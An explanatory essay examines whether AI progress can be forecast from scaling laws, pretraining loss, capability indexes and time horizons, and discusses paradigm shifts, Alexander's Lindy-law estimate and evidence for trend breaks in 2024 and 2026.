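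A scaling law also differs from a trend over time. The law relates loss to compute under one recipe, while a chart of loss by release date combines the effects of growing compute and changing recipes. Cotra and Denain calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. The published chart plots loss against release date, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the speedup came from larger runs and how much from better recipes. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help to separate the two.

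Changing the recipe can even change the unit of measurement, because loss is averaged per token and tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, divide text differently. Suppose one tokenizer divides a file into 100 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.9 per token, for a total of 90. If another tokenizer divides the file into 80 longer tokens, a model that predicts the whole file equally well still has a total loss of 90, but its loss per token is 1.125. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI's record may not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small.

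The history of scaling laws gives little evidence that loss is predictable when the training recipe changes. The move from the 2020 advice to Chinchilla's was such a change, and almost nobody who relied on the earlier law expected it. To predict the loss of models several years ahead, forecasters have to extend the trend over time and hope that algorithmic progress continues at a similar rate. Chip forecasters do the same, but they have a much longer record to work from.

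### Why are benchmark scores harder to predict than loss?

Even if a developer knows what a model's loss will be, its scores on individual benchmarks may still be hard to forecast, partly because of how researchers calculate them. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows the calculation step by step for five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks.

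The calculation starts with the probability a model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. Researchers then keep only the probabilities of the listed choices and rescale them to add up to one. Finally, they mark the answer right if the correct choice has the highest probability and wrong otherwise.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely the result for each question tracked training compute. On one science benchmark, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions before the rescaling, but for only about 40% afterward. Marking the answers right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

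To forecast a model's score on a multiple-choice question, a researcher would need to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the correct one, and ordinary scaling laws do not cover the wrong answers. In an invented example, a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 3%, with the rest going to text that is not among the choices. A larger model doubles the probability of the correct answer to 4%. If the wrong answer stays at 3%, the model's score on this question rises from zero to one. If the wrong answer rises to 5%, the score stays at zero, even though the probability of the correct answer has still doubled.

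Some researchers had hoped to avoid the jumps by giving partial credit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from a perfect answer. It did not restore the lost correlation because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong choices. Averaging helps more. In work they cite, Samir Gadre and colleagues found clearer trends after combining dozens of benchmarks. Random jumps on single questions partly cancel out in a large average, as small inventions do in a technological trajectory. This is one reason to forecast a capability index instead of a single test.

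OpenAI had some success using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict one ability, how often GPT-4 would solve most of a set of short programming problems. The predictions were less accurate for the easiest group and, like the prediction of GPT-4's loss, depended on a fixed recipe. The study by Schaeffer and colleagues is limited to multiple-choice questions and models of up to about 13 billion parameters, while people now mostly want to know whether a model can finish a long task.

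### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of post-training, such as reinforcement learning that rewards the model for solving problems in mathematics or programming. Epoch AI estimates that the methods behind reasoning models, which appeared in September 2024, cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. It estimates that a developer using these methods could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, and match a model that would otherwise have needed $200 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training.

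Pachocki nonetheless proposed in November 2026 that developers use loss to decide when to slow down. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the debate, he favors loss because it condenses many abilities into one number and does not reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmarks do. It could also give early warning of untested abilities before the potentially riskier stage of reinforcement learning begins.

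In December Kaplan, who was also the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, replied with counterexamples from OpenAI's own record. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and models with nearly the same loss had very different scores. The table uses the figures that 机器之心 took from his charts:

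| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 27 points and the loss fell by 0.141, about 70 times as much. A single formula based only on loss could not describe both changes. GPT-4.5 is an even clearer exception, since it had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The problem also occurs outside OpenAI, since the Claude Sonnet models mentioned earlier improved by about ten points at the same loss.

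*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. That fits the table reasonably well. A model that predicts text better gives developers a stronger base, but how capable it becomes depends on later training. Reinforcement learning may look like an exception to predictable progress only because pretraining loss doesn't measure its effects. A developer could measure how scores rise with the compute used for reinforcement learning and extrapolate that trend.

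Anthropic's more recent models fit the idea of a close link better. 机器之心 gives both loss and index score for seven of them from June to November 2026, including three that Anthropic has not released. Their losses run from 0.250 down to 0.225 and their scores from 169.9 up to 186.3. In 20 of the 21 possible pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. The exception is an internal model from August, which had a lower loss than September's Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less. All seven come from one company that was improving its later training over the same months, so some of this agreement may be due to time. (Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different text, so readers should not compare 0.250 with 0.761.)

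Ivanov's study of open reasoning models helps to separate the two influences by fitting the capability scores of 19 models to a formula with two inputs, pretraining loss and release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. A forecaster who knew both inputs could therefore estimate a model's ability fairly well, at least for models like these. But the release date stands in for improvements after pretraining, so the formula cannot predict what will happen if those improvements speed up or stop.

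An index score also does not show which tasks a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers immediately, and o3, which first reasons at length, both had losses near 0.90. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.76, and an unreleased OpenAI model from November 2026 reached 0.732. After OpenAI published the record, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where", in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. Outsiders could hardly have done so, because they did not have the losses. But even a developer who knows that the next model's loss will be 0.70 may have no earlier model at that loss from which to learn what the new one will be able to do.

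The relation between loss and ability could weaken further if governments or companies limited how low a model's loss could go. Customers do not pay for low loss, so according to 机器之心's account of Kaplan's argument, a developer could make loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for example by changing how quickly the model's learning slows at the end of pretraining. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity because it gives zero probability to some words that occur, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. Past data on loss come from companies that were trying to reduce it, and the relation might not hold for companies with a reason to keep it high.

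## Does AI need a new paradigm, and would one upset the forecasts?

Scaling laws describe one way of building AI, and researchers have changed their methods several times since the 1950s. If they have to change them again, forecasters need to know how long the change would take and whether the old trends would still hold.

### How many paradigms has AI had?

In *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar (2023) counted four paradigms and identified each by its exemplar, the model solution that researchers copied. From the late 1960s to the late 1980s, researchers interviewed experts and wrote down their knowledge as if-then rules. A medical system might contain a rule linking excess bilirubin, a pigment in the blood, to pallor. Software companies came to build simple systems of this kind routinely. Larger ones could take decades to write and often made errors of common sense.

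In the late 1980s and 1990s, researchers turned to statistical learning. They collected examples, such as records of patients with and without pneumonia, and let a program find the relationship that best predicted the diagnosis. But people still had to describe each case in terms the program could use, such as by turning a scan into entries like "inflammation". Deep learning removed much of this work by training networks with many layers directly on images, sound or text. Dhar's fourth paradigm began with large pretrained models such as GPT-3, which developers train once and then use for many tasks.

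Other writers count differently. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, stops at three, with deep learning as the last, and Moggi contrasted only two. One way to test the label is to ask whether each change replaced the field's model solutions and standards:

| Change | Model solution | Standard of success | New paradigm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules to statistical learning | an expert's rule → a model fitted to examples | traceable reasoning → accurate prediction | yes |
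| Statistical learning to deep learning | features chosen by people → features learned from raw data | mathematical guarantees → benchmark scores | yes |
| Deep learning to large pretrained models | one model per task → one model for many tasks | benchmark scores, increasingly on tasks outside the training | for some fields |
| Pretrained models to reasoning models | the same networks, with more training and time to reason | benchmark scores | no |

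The move to deep learning most clearly qualifies as a paradigm shift in how it changed the field's standards. Nguyen points out that researchers in statistical learning preferred models simple enough to analyze, and proved theorems about how well they would do on new data. They expected very large models to do worse, because such models could memorize quirks of the training examples. Deep networks often did better as they grew, which was an anomaly in Kuhn's sense. Most of the field accepted the better scores without waiting for an explanation.

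Large pretrained models are a harder case because, as Kuhn observed, a revolution for one group can look like ordinary progress to its neighbors. Developers still train deep networks by the same basic procedure, so an engineer who built image recognition systems in 2015 would find much of the work familiar. But language researchers had built separate systems for translation, summarization and question answering, and now one model did all three. Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2023) write in *First Tragedy, then Parse* that ChatGPT's success gave many of these researchers an existential crisis.

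Reasoning models extended the existing paradigm, whether or not they changed the trends. Developers build them by adding reinforcement learning to the same pretrained networks. People who say AI needs a new paradigm could therefore mean a change as small as this one or as large as the move away from hand-written rules, and the forecast depends on which they mean.

### Does more computation decide which methods win?

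*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. When computing power is fixed, researchers do best by adding what they know about the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and much more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes. Methods that build in human knowledge tend to be too complicated to take advantage of the extra computation.

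Sutton's examples come from several fields. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to encode how people understand the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

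This lesson is a reason to expect that some method will make good use of more computation, but it doesn't imply that language models will. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and both are broader than any one design. He also wanted AI that discovers things as people do, rather than AI that contains what people have already discovered. A critic of language models could quote that against systems trained on human writing.

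Computation also has to be of the right kind. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Unsuitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Hooker dates backpropagation, the standard way of training them, to 1963, and researchers had combined it with deep networks for images by 1989. But neural networks need huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, while ordinary processors worked through instructions one at a time and spent much of their time waiting for memory. Most of the specialized AI machines of the 1980s and early 1990s didn't help, because engineers had designed them for the programming languages of rule-based AI.

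The solution was graphics chips, which were made to draw images for video games. In the 2000s researchers found that these chips could also do the multiplications for neural networks in parallel. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognize cats. A year later, by Hooker's account, another team solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

Neural networks were general and could use large amounts of computation even during the decades when other methods outperformed them. Someone who knew Sutton's lesson in 1990 and extrapolated Moore's law correctly would still have had trouble predicting when neural networks would overtake those methods, because that depended on GPUs, which were developed for video games.

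Hooker expected specialized AI chips to make it more expensive to pursue ideas outside the mainstream. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics chips and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it repeatedly. If manufacturers design their chips around transformers, text diffusion may lack efficient hardware even if it is the better method in the long run. Such claims are hard to check, as Hooker acknowledged, because nobody can observe how well an idea would have worked on chips that don't exist.

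### What happened when an earlier era of scale ended?

Language models have changed method once during a period of steady scaling. In 2005 Franz Och of Google showed translation researchers a chart on which each doubling of the training text raised the quality score of machine translation by about the same amount, much as in a modern scaling law. The largest system had learned from more than a trillion words on over a thousand processor cores. Och's models relied on counts of how often short sequences of words occurred, rather than on neural networks.

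Saphra and colleagues describe how this era ended after more than a decade. Researchers had proposed the basic design of neural translation in 1997 and had used neural language models in translation by 2006, but these ideas had little influence until graphics chips became powerful enough. In 2013 two researchers revived the 1997 design. Neural systems soon dominated the annual translation contests, and in 2016 Google Translate switched to them. Research on the older method quickly declined.

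A forecaster who extended Och's curve would have been about right for ten years and then underestimated progress. Saphra and colleagues conclude that a new paradigm can change the scaling coefficients themselves (how much each doubling of data or compute helps). The history also suggests that a new paradigm can take over within about three years once suitable hardware exists, though in this case that hardware arrived 16 years after the idea. This is one transition in one field, so it shows what can happen but not how often.

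### The case that present methods will run out

Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in Seoul on October 12, 2026, that the next breakthrough would not come from large language models. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) reports that he expects it to come from "world models", systems that learn physical laws and causes well enough to predict what an action will do. He argued that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun granted that language models are very good at programming and mathematics, but said this is because these tasks involve predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

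Yann LeCun considers language models a dead end, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). He also has a commercial interest in being right. He left Meta in late 2025, and his company AMI Labs is staking $1.03 billion on an alternative, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). Some language model researchers have reached a similar view. Louis Castricato began to feel he was hitting a dead end in his eighth year of studying the models, according to AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026).

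Other skeptics want to keep more of the existing methods. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects future AI to combine deep learning with something else. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that AI is in an "era of research", in which new ideas matter more than larger models. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks Sutskever's claim was early but partly right. AI agents that write code are making experiments much easier, so a good idea may soon matter more than good engineering. But Lambert does not expect easier experiments to make the models "dramatically different in nature".

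The Stanford AI100 report of November 2026, a review by 12 experts, describes scaling as a paradigm that is running into limits on data and compute, which is shifting the frontier toward reasoning (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*). The panel, which included Hooker, expects smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Developers could make all of these changes within the present paradigm. The panel also wrote that if the recent pace continues, the next five years should be as surprising as the last five.

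LeCun's argument is the most ambitious of these and resembles what Constant called a presumptive anomaly. Language models are still improving, but LeCun infers from the way they work that they will fail at something important. The aerodynamicists who had doubts about propellers could calculate roughly the speed at which problems would start. LeCun gives no comparable figure, so forecasters cannot use his argument to predict when a trend will change. The argument also depends on which features of the models developers keep fixed. Developers already train models on images and sound as well as text, and if that teaches the models enough about the physical world, the predicted limit may move, as the limits of optical lithography did.

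### Alexander's calculation

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies that the skeptics could be right about language models and still be wrong to feel safe. Whether they are safe depends on how soon a successor would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do virtually all the intellectual work that people do. He estimates this using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

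One way to derive the rule is to assume that the present is a random moment in a method's life. Suppose that the method has lasted $a$ years so far and will last $T$ years in total. The fraction $a/T$ is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The method survives for more than $t$ further years if $T$ is greater than $a + t$, which is the same as $a/T$ being less than $a/(a+t)$. Therefore

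$$P(\text{no successor within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer appeared in 2017, so $a = 9$. The chance of no successor within three years is 9/12, which leaves a 25% chance that one arrives. Within nine years, the chance is 50%. More generally, the chance of a successor reaches $p$ after $ap/(1-p)$ years. The table applies this to four of the milestones on Alexander's list, counting from 2026:

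| Change as large as | Age | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

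Alexander uses the rows for the transformer and deep learning. He argues that even someone who thinks AGI needs a change as large as one of these should give a 25% chance that it comes within three to five years. People who think language models are sufficient expect AGI to take about that long.

The arithmetic is correct, but the same formula gives a 25% chance that the transformer has no successor for more than 27 years. Alexander stresses the early quarter of the distribution, and a skeptic could just as well stress the late quarter. His numbers are a good reason not to be confident that AGI is far away, but they do little to show that it is near.

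People also didn't pick 2026 at random to ask about the transformer's successor. They ask because the transformer has become so important and because some of them think they can see its limits. Lindy's law doesn't account for this information. It also implies that a method becomes less likely to be replaced as it ages. Under the law, the yearly chance of a successor to the transformer is about 11% now and would fall to about 6% after nine more years without one. Kuhn's account suggests that the chance instead rises as a paradigm's anomalies accumulate.

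Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter, since the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI itself is starting to help. One can apply the same rule to research effort instead of years. If effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and keeps doing so, the chance of a successor to the transformer reaches 25% in about one year and 50% in less than three. But this assumes that ideas stay equally hard to find. In chips, an 18-fold increase in research only kept progress at the same rate, and if AI is similar, counting in years is about right. AI research assistants may also help the existing paradigm more than a new one. Lambert expects AI to automate much of the research on pretraining within two or three years, but mainly the work of choosing designs and data for the current class of models.

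The choice of milestones matters at least as much as the formula. Alexander lists only discoveries "on the road to modern LLMs", so he leaves out hand-written rules and statistical learning, which occupied most of the field for much of the 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and modern deep learning. Kurzweil's chart of computing technologies has the same weakness. An observer in 1976 who applied Lindy's law to the multi-layer perceptron would have given its successor an even chance of arriving by 1985, but modern deep learning didn't arrive until 2010.

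The next paradigm also may not be the one AGI needs. If there is an even chance that it is, the 25% chance within three years becomes about 12%.

### Could laboratories scale a new method at once?

ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up, and since the leading developers now have the chips, he thinks they could quickly train a new kind of model at full size. If language models stopped improving, he expects "a few months of confusion" while developers try ideas they already have, after which progress would resume where it stopped, at about the same rate. On this view, forecasters can extrapolate from the progress of language models even if those models never reach AGI.

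Because of the hardware lottery, developers will probably look first at methods that run well on the chips they own, and they could scale those quickly. But the best successor to current methods may not run well on those chips. In 2020 Hooker estimated that developing a new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years. Today's leading developers could easily afford that, but the delay would be significant, and they would also have to replace chips worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

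Developers also need to learn how to use their compute. After the transformer was introduced, researchers took five years to work out how to divide compute well between model size and data. They now know to run scaling experiments early and have AI agents to help, so they would probably learn faster next time. But a few months still seems optimistic for a method that behaves very differently from the transformer.

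Alexander's two arguments are also hard to reconcile. Suppose present methods stop yielding progress in 2030. Lindy's law gives a 31% chance that a successor to the transformer has arrived by then. If none has, the chance of one arriving in the following year is only 7%. Expecting a delay of a few months requires assuming that developers would search far more effectively once forced to, or that a workable successor already exists unrecognized.

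Neural translation is an encouraging precedent, because the idea was ready when it was needed. However, chipmakers never restored the old trend in clock rates after 2004, despite having plenty of money and strong reasons to do so.

A delay would matter more to forecasts now than it would have a few years ago. At METR's recent estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, a three-year pause would leave a forecast of AI time horizons too high by a factor of about 1,000. At the earlier rate of one doubling every 7 months, the factor would be about 35. A better successor paradigm could later recover some of the lost progress.

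### What do the results of 2026 suggest?

Present methods are still improving results in the areas developers measure most. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than in previous years, Anthropic's newer models improved in both loss and general capability, and AI settled the exponent of matrix multiplication. Kaplan also disclosed that some leading Claude models used modest training compute, which is evidence against the idea that developers can now progress only by buying more compute.

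Alexander makes the slightly different claim that language models still "convert scale to results". OpenAI's record cannot confirm this, because it does not separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better training recipes. If recipes explain much of the improvement, the AI100 panel could be right that scaling is meeting limits, even while the paradigm as a whole keeps advancing quickly.

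Some apparent limits of AI have turned out to be puzzles that could be solved within the existing paradigm. In July 2023 Dhar reported that ChatGPT misread the sentence "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small", taking "it" to mean the trophy. He presented this kind of common sense as a challenge for a paradigm that was still emerging. Later language models handle such sentences easily, and they still use the transformer.

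The skeptics' best reply is that most of this progress is where they would expect it. LeCun accepts that language models do well in mathematics and programming, and many of the tests with the steepest trends are in these subjects. More progress in them is therefore weak evidence against him. Nguyen notes that current models cannot keep learning from new experience over long periods, and suggests that this weakness may persist partly because researchers lack good benchmarks for it. A capability index will not show that an ability has stalled if none of its tests measure it.

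The need for a new paradigm would therefore affect some forecasts much more than others. One trend can continue after another stalls, as transistor counts kept rising after clock rates levelled off. A forecast of the length of software tasks AI can complete might hold for years without a new paradigm, while a forecast of household robots or AGI made from the same data could be far too early. Better evidence would come from tracking how much practice AI systems need to learn an unfamiliar physical task, or how much they improve over months on the same job. If systems built on language models improved quickly on those measures too, LeCun's case would be much weaker.

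## Did the trend in AI progress break in 2024 and again in 2026?

Scores can start to rise faster without a change of paradigm. Several measures of AI ability have climbed more steeply since reasoning models appeared in 2024, even though these models use the same kind of network as earlier models. In 2026 the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models also began to fall much faster. Forecasters need to know whether these were trend breaks (lasting changes in a trend's slope or level), because a line fitted across a break doesn't describe the years on either side of it.

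Breaks are hard to prove when there are few models. Suppose a capability index rises by 10 points a year and a new model comes out every six months. After the third model, an invention adds a one-time 10 points, so the first five scores are 0, 5, 10, 25 and 30. The best straight line through them rises by 16 points a year, although the underlying rate never changed. A year after the fifth model, the true score would be 40, but extending the line gives 46. A forecaster has to distinguish a jump like this from a change in slope, and both from random variation.

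### Epoch AI's test for a break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a break in four measures. Two were the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from several mathematics benchmarks and the fourth from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks.

To put models on a common scale when the questions differ greatly in difficulty, Epoch AI assumed that the probability of a correct answer is

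$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If $a = 1$, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. One more unit of ability raises its chance to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. Raw scores therefore flatten near the top even if ability keeps rising steadily. The formula also determines how far apart two abilities are, so a different formula could make a straight trend look bent.

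Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure:

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | steady progress throughout |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest | a new level and a new steady rate |
| Line with at most one bend | the data determine whether and where it bends | a new steady rate from some date |
| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | very gradual acceleration |
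| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | the rate rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | gradual acceleration |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | the rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | infinite ability on a finite date |

Because flexible curves can fit noise, Epoch AI compared the curves by hindcasting. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the error on later models. It then repeated the test, adding one more model to the fit each time. The main measure was the average error on models released within the next six months.

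They also tried several ways of choosing the data. In one, they kept only models that set a record, and in another, only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In a third, they filled in the days between records, because a busier release schedule can look like faster progress. They also left out individual observations to see whether that changed which curve came out best.

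Three of the four measures clearly sped up relative to a single linear trend from 2023 onward. Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted these three best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast.

The result is less precise than it sounds, because several of the accelerating curves predicted individual measures about as well. A steeper straight line and a gentle exponential give nearly the same forecast over six months but very different forecasts over five years, because only the exponential keeps accelerating. Epoch AI concluded that progress had accelerated but could not determine a precise growth rate.

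The researchers also separated reasoning models from other models only after they knew that reasoning models had become important. Someone forecasting in early 2024 would not have had that category. The split does not identify what caused any change in the trend, because within the same few months developers relied more on reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning and used more compute on each answer.

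### Why did one measure not speed up?

A single straight line predicted WeirdML V2 best. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. If this is right, the speedup applies mainly to the kinds of work developers train models for.

Alternatively, the test may have missed a real break. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, so the earlier slope was uncertain, and the later one would have had to be much steeper for the test to detect a difference.

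The three measures that sped up mostly cover mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can often check the answers. Agreement among these measures is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated ones would be. Epoch AI warned that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have improved as fast.

### The time horizon since 2024

METR's original report estimated that time horizons had doubled every 7 months since 2019, but noted that progress might have sped up in 2024 to one doubling every 3 to 5 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's later update, explains that this suggestion was speculative because it relied on six data points. With more models from 2024 and 2025, the estimated doubling time was about 3.5 months, and Kinniment and colleagues found 3.6 months in November 2026. The trend therefore seems to have broken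 once, around 2024, and to have kept nearly the same pace since.

Errors in the human completion times are unlikely to explain the change. When ErnestScribbler accounted for people who had tried a task and failed, models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Cutting the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 would take an error about five times as large.

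The time-horizon scale may explain some of the apparent acceleration. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models that improved at a constant rate would pass quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range, and the chart would show an acceleration.

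The longest horizon reached about an hour in March 2025, so the easy stretch could have exaggerated the speedup of 2024 but cannot explain later growth. According to Kinniment and colleagues, public models had horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one about every four months, although METR had introduced new and harder tasks by then.

### The bend in OpenAI's loss

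The case for a break in 2026 comes mostly from the record of pretraining loss that OpenAI published in November. Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR fitted two connected lines to it, which can be written as

$$L(t) = L_0 - s_1 t - (s_2 - s_1)\max(0,\ t - t_b)$$

Loss falls by $s_1$ a year until the date $t_b$ and by $s_2$ a year afterward. The fitted date of the bend is February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by 2% a year before the bend and by 14% a year after it.

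With only 13 models, the ratio depends on how one draws the lines. METR gives a range of about four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was so small. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and that steady improvement resumed only with GPT-5.3. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, which suggests that OpenAI built them on much the same pretrained network. Each such release adds a point to the flat part of the chart. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra about two and a half years later, loss fell by 0.143, or 0.057 a year, which is 2.6 times the earlier slope. Including the pause in the average therefore removes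 much of the acceleration.

Anthropic's record, which Kaplan published on December 4, 2026, provides a partial check and goes back to the first Claude model of 2023. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. 机器之心 reports that the newest model on Anthropic's chart, an unreleased one from November, had a much lower loss than its predecessors. The two companies used different test texts, so one can compare the shapes of their curves but not their slopes.

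### What could have made loss fall faster?

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues that the null hypothesis should be that delayed work arrived all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's account, it was well known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, and once its engineers solved the problem, they could apply the accumulated research and use computing capacity already available for it. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another one.

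Larger training runs are part of that account but could also be a cause by themselves. Ordinary scaling laws have diminishing returns, so METR expected a slowdown rather than an acceleration. Even without diminishing returns, a slope seven times as steep requires compute to grow seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale. If OpenAI had been increasing its pretraining compute 5-fold a year, it would have had to start increasing it $5^7$-fold, or about 78,000-fold, a year, which is impossible. If the earlier growth had been only 1.3-fold a year, $1.3^7$, or about 6-fold, would have been enough. Larger runs are therefore a plausible explanation only if OpenAI had hardly scaled up pretraining before, as gw believes.

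A third explanation is that AI had begun to speed up the research behind these models. The timing fits poorly with the start of the bend. Developers pretrain a model months before they release it, so AI would have had to make a large difference to research done in 2025. Its strongest effect may come later. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, made partly with AI, could arrive as early as 2027.

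The bend might also come from the measurements. If OpenAI did not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the earlier progress would look too small. If the new tokenizer cuts the test code into 5% fewer tokens, for example, a loss of 0.904 on the new scale is equivalent to about 0.859 on the old one. That hidden improvement of 0.045, spread over three years, would raise the earlier slope from 0.022 to about 0.037 a year and lower the ratio of the slopes from seven to about four. A tokenizer change in 2024 could make the bend look sharper, but it would not make loss start falling in 2026.

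The choice of test text also matters, because OpenAI used only a small sample of its own code. Raschka expects some gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include in the training mix. A developer that added more code would probably reduce loss more on code than on other text. Using the same test set for every model removes some of the random variation between models, but we can't tell from it whether the improvement extends to other kinds of text.

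These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What should happen next | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed work arriving at once | the fall in loss slows when the backlog runs out | loss keeps falling as steeply for another two years |
| Larger training runs | loss follows a smooth curve when plotted against compute | newer models have much lower loss with the same compute |
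| AI speeding up research | loss falls as fast or faster without faster growth in compute | developers that use AI just as heavily see no speedup |
| Flaws in measurement | the bend shrinks on other text, or when loss is measured per character | several different test sets show the same bend |

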